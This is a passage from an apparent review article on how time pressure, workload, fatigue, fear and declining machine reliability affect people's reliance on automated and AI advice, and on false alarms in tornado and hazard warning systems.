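| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes both inferior and wrong recommendations. When people saw the advice from the start, the timers raised acceptance of bad advice from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. The increase was smaller when people had to answer before seeing the advice, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal.

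Their first experiment, with 159 people, did not show a significant increase. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and people kept hurrying in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, which made the two kinds of block hard to compare. This hurrying also suggests that emergency workers who have just rushed through one case may rush through the next, even if they have more time for it.

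In an older experiment, reported in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice and Keller, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Here too, hurried participants depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. As a later paper, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarises it, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

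### Three reasons to follow more

A hurried person might follow a machine more often for at least three reasons. Suppose a warden in a smoky building has to decide whether a corridor is safe, and a guidance system indicates that it is.

- **Weaker evidence of her own.** She has only a second to look down the corridor, so her own impression is worth less than usual.
- **Less checking.** She could look at a second camera that would show whether the system is right, but she doesn't take the time.
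- **A bias towards agreement.** She has seen as much as she would have without the hurry, but she gives the system's answer more weight than she otherwise would.

Anchoring could be one cause of a bias towards agreement. People often start from a suggested answer and adjust away from it, and Swaroop and colleagues argue that hurried people may stop adjusting too soon. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people with more time moved further from an AI's suggestion and relied more on their own knowledge.

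The face-matching experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of weaker evidence. Participants had no deadline for their final answer and could not check the system's verdict against the faces, which had already gone. The results suggest that hurried participants switched more mainly because they had more errors to correct, which is also how Hua and colleagues explain it. The number of switches was 48% of the number of first errors after two seconds, 49% after five and 46% after ten. If time pressure had also increased a bias towards agreement, the percentage should have been higher at the shorter times. This is a rough measure, since about one switch in twelve followed wrong advice.

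Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured checking directly. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, participants uncovered the image bit by bit by moving a small window over it, which let the researchers record how much of each bag a person inspected before answering. For half of the session, participants also had an aid that was right 85% of the time.

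Bags without a weapon are the most informative, because the search can't end with finding one. People searched these bags less thoroughly when they had only five seconds, and they also stopped earlier when they had the aid. But the aid did not reduce searching more under the shorter time limit than under the longer one, and Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried participants depended on it more.

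Any of three explanations could account for the results with the imaginary aliens. Hurried participants may have skipped checking the AI's recommendation against the rules, which stayed on the screen. They may have anchored on the recommendation. Or they may have independently made the same mistakes as the AI more often, since hurried people without advice scored only 0.51. The experimenters counted every acceptance of bad advice as overreliance, even if the person would have chosen the same medicine alone.

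Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied when people were under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues report that the study found no consistent increase in reliance when people had less time to study a problem before their first answer. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced reliance. If hurry made people generally more likely to agree, having less time to reconsider should have increased reliance.

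Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer they have first, which is the machine's if they see it before deciding and their own otherwise. This would fit the results of both Cao and Swaroop, but neither experiment tested it directly. A better test would vary the order of the advice and the time available before and after it, and record what people looked at.

### When greater reliance is the right response

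People have more reason to follow a machine when a deadline, or smoke, makes them less accurate but doesn't affect the machine. In the face-matching experiment, the system was right in about nine out of ten disagreements, but participants switched to its answer in only about half of them. They would have done better by following it more often at every time limit, including the longest.

Hurried participants in Shaw and Nave's study would have done better by always copying the chatbot's answer, even though it was wrong about half the time. They solved 33% of puzzles alone and 39% when the chatbot was available, but would have solved about 50% by copying it every time. Participants without a deadline would not have gained from this, because they solved 52% of the puzzles with the chatbot available.

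In the luggage experiment, by contrast, participants were right on 88% of bags without the aid and 86% with it, averaged over both time limits. The aid was right 85% of the time, so it could do little to help most of them, and Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants were sensible not to depend on it more. In the hotel review experiment, half of the AI's advice was wrong by design, so people whose own judgments were only slightly better than chance had almost nothing to gain or lose by following it more often.

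Working faster can also justify some extra errors. At the average speeds and scores that Swaroop and colleagues report, a hurried participant would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with advice shown from the start, 17 if they had to answer before seeing the advice, and 14 with no advice. So showing advice from the start might help the most patients in a crowded clinic, although people would accept more bad advice. But in this calculation, a wrong medicine only wastes a turn. If wrong medicines did serious harm, having people answer first might be better, even though it is slower.

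The best time to show advice may also differ from person to person. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of people under time pressure, the half who accepted the most bad advice scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice from the start and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way.

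### Workload

A heavy workload can keep people from checking advice even when they have enough time for the decision itself. A dispatcher with one caller may be able to check her software's advice in 20 seconds, but with three callers she may not check it even if she has a minute, because she spends that minute on the other two.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency about automation to this competition for attention. Closely watching a machine that seldom fails usually achieves nothing, so a person with several tasks attends more to those that need manual work. When the machine does fail, the person may not be looking at it, or may look at the display without taking in what it shows. They argue that automation bias has partly the same cause, because people who act on wrong advice have often paid too little attention to the evidence against it.

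On this account, a heavy workload should be especially likely to make people miss problems that the machine failed to flag. It should also make extra time less useful, unless someone takes over the other tasks. The deadline experiments do not test either point well, because participants had one task at a time and received advice on every case.

Competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found it even when people had only one task, and that suggested the difficulty of checking a machine's output may also matter. The pathologists in their own study also had a single task, yet wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgment in about 7% of cases.

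### Sleep loss

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) tested how tiredness affects people's use of decision aids. At the time, researchers knew a fair amount about how an aid's reliability affects performance but little about the effect of the operator's condition. Participants used an aid to manage faults in a simulated control task, once during the day and once at night after a long period awake.

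The aids helped tired participants keep up their performance on the main task. Those participants were also more careful with the aids than when rested, and less prone to complacency and automation bias. But they did worse on a secondary task, so they seem to have protected the main task by taking effort away from the secondary one.

This result fits the idea that attention matters, but it also shows that people who know they are impaired can choose to check more. The experiment covered one night in a laboratory. A rescue coordinator on the fifth day of a flood, with several urgent jobs and nobody to take over, may not have a less important task to neglect to make time for checking.

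### Fear and acute stress

There is even less evidence on fear, and some of the most relevant work concerns advice from people, not machines. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) made some participants anxious, for example by showing them a frightening film clip, and then offered them another person's advice on estimation tasks. Anxious participants were less confident in their own judgment, relied more on the advice, and were worse at distinguishing good advice from bad.

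This suggests that fear can make people rely more on advice even when their own evidence is no weaker. The film clip did not change what participants could see, but it made them trust their own judgment less. In the face-matching experiment, too, people switched most when they felt least sure. A frightened person might therefore follow a machine more even when she can judge the situation as well as it can. But people may respond differently to advice from a machine, and anxiety left over from a film is much milder than the fear of dying in a fire.

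Fear could also make people rely on a machine less. Swaroop and colleagues note that stress can narrow perception and reduce working memory. Narrowed attention may lead someone to obey a loud alarm without looking around, or to miss the alarm because they are staring at flames.

In the experiments with deadlines, people judged photographs, puzzles, hotel reviews and imaginary patients, and the most a mistake could lose them was a small payment. Even the pathologists judged stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. These experiments show how people use advice when they are short of time, but they give little basis for predicting what people will do when they fear for their lives.

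## Do people notice when a machine's advice gets worse?

A machine's accuracy on one set of data doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data, as *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out. Software that detects cardiac arrests on emergency calls is trained on recordings of earlier calls. If most of those callers spoke one language on clear lines, the software may do badly after a bridge collapse, when hundreds of people shout over traffic in several languages. Computer scientists call this kind of change in a model's inputs covariate shift, and *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) is an early study of how people rely on models when it happens.

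Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, also note that noisy sensor data can make advice unreliable even if the algorithm is perfect. A flooded river gauge may keep sending its last normal reading, and a route planner may still list a bridge that the flood has destroyed. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, add that cyberattacks and bad weather can affect the systems that help air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

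### Why the user may not see it

A machine's advice may look the same after it gets worse. Software that sorts calls into "arrest" and "no arrest" will usually pick one of the two even for a call unlike any in its training data, and may report high confidence. Some displays show when a machine's confidence changes, but users without a useful display have to judge the machine's accuracy from other clues.

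One clue is how often the machine agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people use this as a guide when they have little information about a model's performance. It works poorly when they are not very accurate themselves. For a question with two possible answers and independent errors, with a and h again standing for the machine's and the person's accuracy:

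chance that they agree = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose the machine's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. A dispatcher who is right 70% of the time will see the machine agree with her less often, with agreement dropping from 68% to 54%, which she might notice after dozens of calls. If she is right only 55% of the time, agreement drops from about 55% to 51%, and she would need hundreds of calls to notice. If a bad phone line leads her and the machine to make the same mistakes, they may even agree more often as both get worse.

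### How quickly could someone learn?

Users who find out whether the advice was right still need time to adjust. A simple model of learning, known as the delta rule, describes how their estimate of a machine's reliability might change:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (observed outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much each new outcome matters.

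Suppose a dispatcher believes that her software is right 95% of the time, and a storm reduces its true reliability to 60%. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate will still be about 88% on average after she sees two outcomes, and 72% after ten. But there is a 36% chance that the first two pieces of advice will both be right, which would make her slightly more confident in the software.

If she is right 70% of the time, she should favour her own judgment as soon as the storm begins, assuming equal stakes. But on average, her estimate of the software's accuracy does not fall below 70% until she learns the twelfth outcome. If hospitals tell her what happened to one patient in five, that will take about 60 calls.

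A higher rate would help her notice the storm's effect sooner, but it would also make her overreact to an isolated mistake by software that is still working well.

| Rate | Expected estimate after 2 outcomes | Expected estimate after 10 outcomes | Estimate after one isolated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Strickland and colleagues tested several learning models on data from 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning in most conditions. On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind the true reliability and never fully caught up.

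The model that fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions combines two delta rules, one slow and one fast. In the model, a person uses the slow estimate by default and switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed. The average fitted learning rates were between 0.01 and 0.04 for the slow rule and between 0.11 and 0.44 for the fast one.

Some students' estimates showed no sign of learning, especially when the change was small. In one experiment, an aid that had been right 90% of the time got worse for 40 decisions and then recovered. Among students whose estimates clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 4% when reliability fell to 30%, 26% when it fell to 50% and 47% when it fell to 70%. Learning is also harder for researchers to detect when the drop is small and temporary, so some of that 47% may have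 noticed it. But these students got immediate feedback on every decision, which emergency workers seldom get.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

Zhang and colleagues describe research suggesting that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so errors disproportionately lower their estimate of a machine's reliability. Errors on easy tasks tend to damage trust more because people notice them more readily.

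Trust can drop sharply after the first failure even if people give failures no extra weight. Under the delta rule, someone with an estimate of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.095 after an error but raises it by only 0.005 after a success. The error has 19 times the effect because it was much more surprising. Returning to 0.95 after the error would take about ten successes in a row. To show that people weigh failures more heavily, researchers would need to find a higher learning rate for failures than for successes.

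In the 2025 driving experiment *How Can I Trust You?*, participants' trust fell after the automation first failed. Their trust was rising again within ten seconds after a second failure ended, and it kept rising while the system worked. A visible failure can lower trust quickly, but the effect may not last.

Jones and colleagues found no clear imbalance between the effects of a chatbot's successes and failures when people learned the correct answer after each conversation. Over four conversations, the rate at which an always-right chatbot persuaded participants who disagreed with it rose from 80% to 95%. The rate fell from 56% to 35% for a chatbot that was always wrong, and from 77% to 54% for one that was right half the time. People who started with too much trust would become harder to persuade even if they weighed successes and failures equally, so the decline for the half-right chatbot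 doesn't show that failures count for more.

People sometimes followed advice even after noticing errors. After giving four wrong answers in a row, the bad chatbot still persuaded 61% of participants on a fifth question, which was chosen because they had been unsure of the answer. Those participants rated the chatbot 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things. People in a staged fire also followed a robot they had already seen make a mistake.

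### When reliability declines gradually

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, studied a slower change in reliability. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with help from an automated aid. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group, in steps of ten percentage points, and rose from 50% to 100% for another. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right. The researchers analysed data from 80 of them.

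Stated trust did not change significantly in either group, but reliance shifted slightly in the same direction as the aid's reliability. When participants disagreed with the declining aid, the share of cases in which they switched to its answer fell by about three percentage points with each step. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the other group's trend. Participants may have noticed that they were disagreeing with the aid more often, but the experiment did not test this.

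Feedback after every image did not make trust follow reliability either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the gradual changes with 80 people who saw the correct answer each time. Those who started with a reliable aid reported higher trust than the other group throughout, even after the aid had become no better than chance. Their accuracy also followed the aid's reliability more closely, which suggests they kept relying on it as it got worse.

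This seems to conflict with the ship experiments, in which estimates did follow reliability. The conflict may be partly due to the different questions asked. The students estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right, while Holland and Neyedli asked people every ten images how far they agreed that they could trust the system. People may lower their estimate of a machine's accuracy without changing their general attitude towards it.

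*CRiDiT* (2026), which measured changes in trust as people worked with an AI system, also found that participants' trust did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the system got worse. The pattern was similar for experts and non-experts, but 25 cases are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

### The Resilience Stress Test

Liu proposed the Resilience Stress Test in November 2026 to measure how much of their performance people keep when an AI's advice gets worse. The method divides performance after the change by performance before it, averages the shortfall over time and subtracts that average from 1. A score of 1 means no loss of performance, and 0 means a total loss.

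Liu applied it to data from an experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which 100 people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for 20 trials, then 20% of the time for the last ten.

| Trials | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy | Share of earlier performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% | 30% |
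| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% | 47% |

The shortfalls of 70% and 53% average about 61.5%, which gives a resilience score of 0.385. In the first five trials after the change, participants did about as well as if they had copied the AI every time. They then improved by 12 percentage points, but only four of the 48 people in the individual analysis regained at least 90% of their earlier performance. The change had little effect on the answers participants gave before seeing the advice, so their final accuracy fell because of the advice, not because the chess problems got harder.

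The score probably overstates the harm from the bad advice. Participants had help from a good AI earlier, so even someone who recognised the change at once and ignored all later advice could lose points. Comparing their later accuracy with their unaided accuracy would separate the loss of good help from the damage done by bad advice.

Liu also used a second version of the test, which compares people's answers to the same question before and after they see wrong advice. In a study of art judgments, wrong advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34%. Among 223 dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience, accuracy fell from 51% to 44%. The professionals may have been better at resisting wrong advice, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

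Knowing their own ability better did not clearly help people cope with bad advice. In a logic experiment with 249 people, a tutorial reduced the average error in self-assessment by about a third among those who had misjudged their performance. But it changed accuracy under misleading advice by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so a moderate benefit is still possible. People may also need to learn to recognise a wrong answer, which is a different skill from judging how well they do overall.

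None of the five studies involved an emergency. The chess data cover only ten trials after the change, so they can't show whether participants would have continued to improve or eventually stopped following the AI. A fall from 80% to 20% is unusually large, and smaller declines may be harder to notice. Liu developed the test while examining existing data sets, so new experiments will have to show how well it works.

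### Errors that look like good advice

The chess AI's reliability changed suddenly, but each bad move could still look reasonable, and plausible errors can be hard to notice even when they are frequent. A car that swerves towards a wall is easier to recognise as faulty.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance that participants believed was from either an AI or other people. The researchers did not tell them that the guidance was wrong half the time. On average, participants agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. The researchers concluded that people used the guidance strategically.

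The researchers' own baseline suggests a less favourable interpretation. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right about 67% of the time. Someone that accurate who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 27 faces where it was right and 13 where it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have added about four matching answers in each case, so it influenced people about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. This estimate is rough because the baseline comes from a different group of people, but it fits the participants' overall accuracy of 66%, almost the same as without guidance.

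People followed the supposed AI and human guidance about equally often. But Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found in *Trust and reliance on AI* that knowing alone that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted both the available contextual information and their own assessment, often with bad results for themselves and others. The effect of an AI label may depend on the task. Their result is more worrying for crises, because it suggests that people may follow bad advice even when they have the evidence to reject it.

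Plausible errors do more harm when the task is difficult. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked students to sort shapes with two aids, used in separate sessions, one right 82% of the time and the other 50%. Students' accuracy was about eight percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice on difficult shapes, and four points lower on easy ones. Wrong advice did more damage when it came from the better aid. The researchers excluded four students who scored below 50% on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, so the results may understate the effect on people who rely heavily on an aid.

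In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed the two aids at random, and the difference in their reliability had less effect on students' performance. The researchers suggest that alternating between the aids made it harder for students to learn how reliable each one was. Operators in a control room that receives warnings from several systems at once may have the same difficulty.

A quick way to check advice can help people use a machine that has become less reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues gave 100 people ten seconds to match military units with enemy targets. A computer recommended a match, and participants could press a button to see the distances it was based on. They were right about 83% of the time without the computer and about 94% of the time when its recommendations were always correct. When 80% of the recommendations were correct, participants were still right about 89%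 of the time, although they did worse on the trials with wrong recommendations.

The researchers divided participants into two groups by genetic variants. The group that checked more often was also more accurate when the recommendation was wrong. This fits the idea that checking helped, although the groups may have differed in other ways. But the button would not have revealed an error if the same failed sensor had supplied both the recommendation and the distances.

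## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

An alarm can sound when there is no danger or fail to sound when there is. Designers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. They often accept more false alarms because a missed fire or tornado does far more harm than an unnecessary warning. That choice makes less sense if false alarms lead people to ignore real ones.

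### How a threshold trades misses for false alarms

A tornado forecaster uses radar images, spotters' reports and other evidence to decide whether to issue a warning. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, represents the evidence about each storm as a score. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than those that don't, but the scores overlap, so they can't perfectly separate the two groups. The forecaster issues a warning when the score passes a threshold.

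Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, applied this model to American warnings from 1986 to 2016. They assumed the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and measured forecasting skill as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The table below shows what the model implies for 1,000 storms. It uses a distance of 1.2, which is within their range for 2008 to 2011, and their working assumption that one in ten storms forecasters consider produces a tornado.

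| Threshold | Tornadoes with a warning | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | Warnings that are true | Storms without a warning that produce a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 479 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | 225 | 24% | 4.3% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 104 | 33% | 5.9% |

Raising the threshold from medium to high removes more than half of the false alarms but leaves 20 more tornadoes without a warning. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false, falls only from 76% to 67%.

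Tornado forecasters also seem to have become more reluctant to issue warnings in 2012. After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, official reviews had called for fewer false alarms. The share of tornadoes that had a warning before they touched down fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016, and the false alarm ratio fell too. Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters' skill had not changed, but that they had begun to demand more evidence before issuing a warning. Shorter warnings also contributed. The additional tornadoes that forecasters missed were mostly weak, so they probably did less harm than their number suggests.

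*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019) argues for low alert thresholds. Acting on an alert makes sense only if it costs less than the damage it could prevent, so anyone who benefits from alerts has to tolerate some false ones. If a system sent alerts only when it predicted damaging shaking, missed alerts would be the most common outcome.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

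Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished acting on an alarm from assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. In principle, people's readiness to act on alarms should depend on how often alarms are true, and their trust in silence should depend on how often there is no danger when the alarm is silent.

One claim is that false alarms make people less willing to act on alarms, while missed faults make them less willing to assume all is well when no alarm sounds. To see the reasoning, suppose an operator flies a drone while a monitor checks its engine for faults. If the monitor often gives false alarms, she may respond slowly when it sounds, but she can leave the gauges alone while it is quiet. If it often misses faults, she should respond quickly to every alarm, but she also has to keep checking the gauges, which leaves less attention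 for flying.

The arithmetic supports the first half of the claim. Suppose 100 of 1,000 readings come from a faulty engine, and the monitor catches 90 of the faults and gives 90 false alarms. Half of its alarms are then true, and when it is silent, the engine is fine 98.8% of the time. If the false alarms double, only a third of the alarms are true, but the engine is still fine during 98.6% of the silent readings, so the operator has almost no reason to trust the silence less.

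Researchers can measure the two responses separately. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) first estimated how much evidence people needed before acting when they had no system to help them. It then measured how much a red cue lowered that requirement and how much a green cue raised it.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tested the claim with four groups who flew simulated drones. One group had no monitor, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where participants looked, and their results were consistent with two separate responses.

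Other experiments found more overlap between the effects of false alarms and misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms damaged both people's response to alarms and their trust in the aid when it was silent, while misses damaged only that trust. In another experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, each kind of error damaged both responses, but false alarms mainly reduced action on alarms and misses mainly reduced trust in silence.

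People may therefore form a general opinion of a system as well as two separate ones. False alarms may affect the general opinion more than misses do, because they interrupt people, whereas a miss can go unnoticed.

Driving experiments have produced different results on how many false alarms it takes to make people ignore warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) tested sounds that warned people of hazards in road scenes. In its second experiment, which added false alarms to misses, participants ignored the sounds whether or not the system was highly reliable. But the paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

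People can miss a danger because they trust a system that gives no alarm. In *The message matters* (2024), people searched for cancers with a detection aid that displayed either "Recall" or "No Recall", and they missed more cancers when it displayed "No Recall". Raising the alarm threshold to keep people willing to act on alarms also makes this kind of error more likely, because more dangers then pass without an alarm.

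### Responding as often as alarms are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that people tend to respond to alarms about as often as they think the alarms are true. If a quarter of alarms are real, they respond to about a quarter. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually worse than responding to every alarm or to none.

In a hypothetical example, an operator receives 100 alarms and cannot tell which 25 are real. Responding to an alarm means a loss of 1 unit, and ignoring a real one means a loss of 20.

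| Policy | Cost of responding | Cost of ignored real alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Respond to a random quarter | 25 | 375 | 400 |
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Matching costs four times as much as always responding. If ignoring a real alarm cost 100 units, it would cost 19 times as much. In general, with p, C and L again standing for the chance of danger, the cost of acting and the loss that acting would prevent:

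extra cost of matching, per alarm = (1 − p)(pL − C)

This is positive when pL is greater than C, which is exactly when the operator should respond to every alarm. When pL is less than C, matching costs p(C − pL) more than ignoring every alarm.

The calculation changes if the operator has other evidence. Someone who checks the gauges and responds only when they support the alarm might also respond to a quarter of alarms, but could catch most of the real ones. An operator's response rate alone doesn't show whether she is choosing well or just matching that rate to the share of alarms that are real.

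### The cry-wolf hypothesis

Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* is the usual reference for the idea that false alarms make a warning system less credible, so people are less likely to respond to the next warning. American tornado warnings offer a good test because roughly three-quarters of them are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they expected 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal. They estimated that false alarms and warning times affect casualties by about the same amount, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by raising or lowering its threshold for issuing warnings.

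This evidence covers deaths and injuries, so it does not show whether people ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people by telephone how they had responded, within weeks of 17 weather events, most of them real tornadoes. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of doing anything, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

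Trainor and colleagues urged caution about this result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture, a problem the casualty study shares.

In online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for each ten-point increase in their estimate.

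People who pay close attention to warnings may notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, so that last result doesn't mean that false alarms encourage people to take shelter. The survey also had limited ability to detect harm from false alarms, because about 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false.

People's accounts of their own reactions are also mixed. In the same surveys, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% agreed that it would make them more critical. People felt more relieved and grateful after a false alarm than during the warning, and no angrier. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) cites a review of hurricane research by Baker (1991), which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate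 again.

The field evidence is compatible with a modest cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings. Many people in these surveys still took shelter after living with very high false alarm ratios, so there is little support for the idea that the public comes to ignore warnings altogether.

### Why actual and perceived false alarm rates differ

People in both surveys greatly underestimated how many warnings were false. Participants in the south-eastern surveys put the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the actual ratios (correlation of 0.01). In the telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was over 50% in most areas.

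Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no way of telling the public when a warning was false, and does not actively publicise its annual false alarm ratios. People have to judge how often warnings are false from what they see and hear.

People also use different definitions of a false alarm. Officially, a tornado warning is false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and 7% mentioned siren tests or malfunctions. A family that hears violent wind and hail during a warning may consider it justified even if no tornado forms, while people 20 kilometres from a real tornado may see nothing and think that an officially successful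 warning was false.

A county's official ratio is therefore a poor measure of what each household has experienced, which may help explain why studies that use it disagree. It is unclear why the actual ratio still predicted behaviour in the telephone interviews when the perceived ratio did not. False alarms might influence people even if they don't keep count, for instance if they see neighbours ignoring the sirens. Or the ratio might reflect some other difference between counties.

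*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found a stronger connection between perception and response. In its regional survey, people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. Perceptions of error also depended partly on the actual record of warnings and tornadoes. These were stated intentions, though, and may differ from what people do when a siren sounds.

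### Icy roads in the laboratory

An experiment can vary how often false alarms occur while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to manage a road maintenance company for 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

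Most of the 354 students in the analysis had a decision aid that recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which differed between groups. Half of the students with the aid also saw the chance of freezing itself. The costs in the table, from LeClerc's dissertation, are expected costs per night, so luck with the weather does not affect them.

| Threshold for advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
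|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only a temperature forecast, with no aid, also averaged $1,084. Always following the aid with the 20% threshold would have cost $920.

Students followed the advice less when the aid gave the most false alarms, which is a cry-wolf effect. But they also followed it less when it gave the fewest, probably because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes. This fits the idea that misses make people distrust an aid when it gives no warning, but the experiment measured compliance with advice to salt and advice not to salt together, so it can't separate the responses to each.

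Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold lowered costs by $59 a night and made students follow the advice more. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports the researchers' view that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

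The false alarm ratio ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show what happens when alarms are almost always false or almost always true. The students also risked little beyond a small cash prize, and they learned the outcome every morning, while evacuees often don't.

Showing people probabilities can also discourage them from acting. In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc set the costs so that salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than students who saw only the temperature, perhaps because a one-in-five chance seemed too small to spend money on. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, found that a forecast combining a recommendation with a probability kept most of the advantages of each.

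### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than two levels, such as "OK", "potentially too high" and "too high". It lets a system report weak evidence without treating it like strong evidence. The 1,000 storms from the start of this section show how that could help. Suppose forecasters used all three thresholds to issue three levels of warning:

| Level of warning | Storms | Tornadoes | Chance of a tornado |
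|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 154 | 50 | 33% |
| Middle | 141 | 20 | 14% |
| Lowest | 274 | 20 | 7% |

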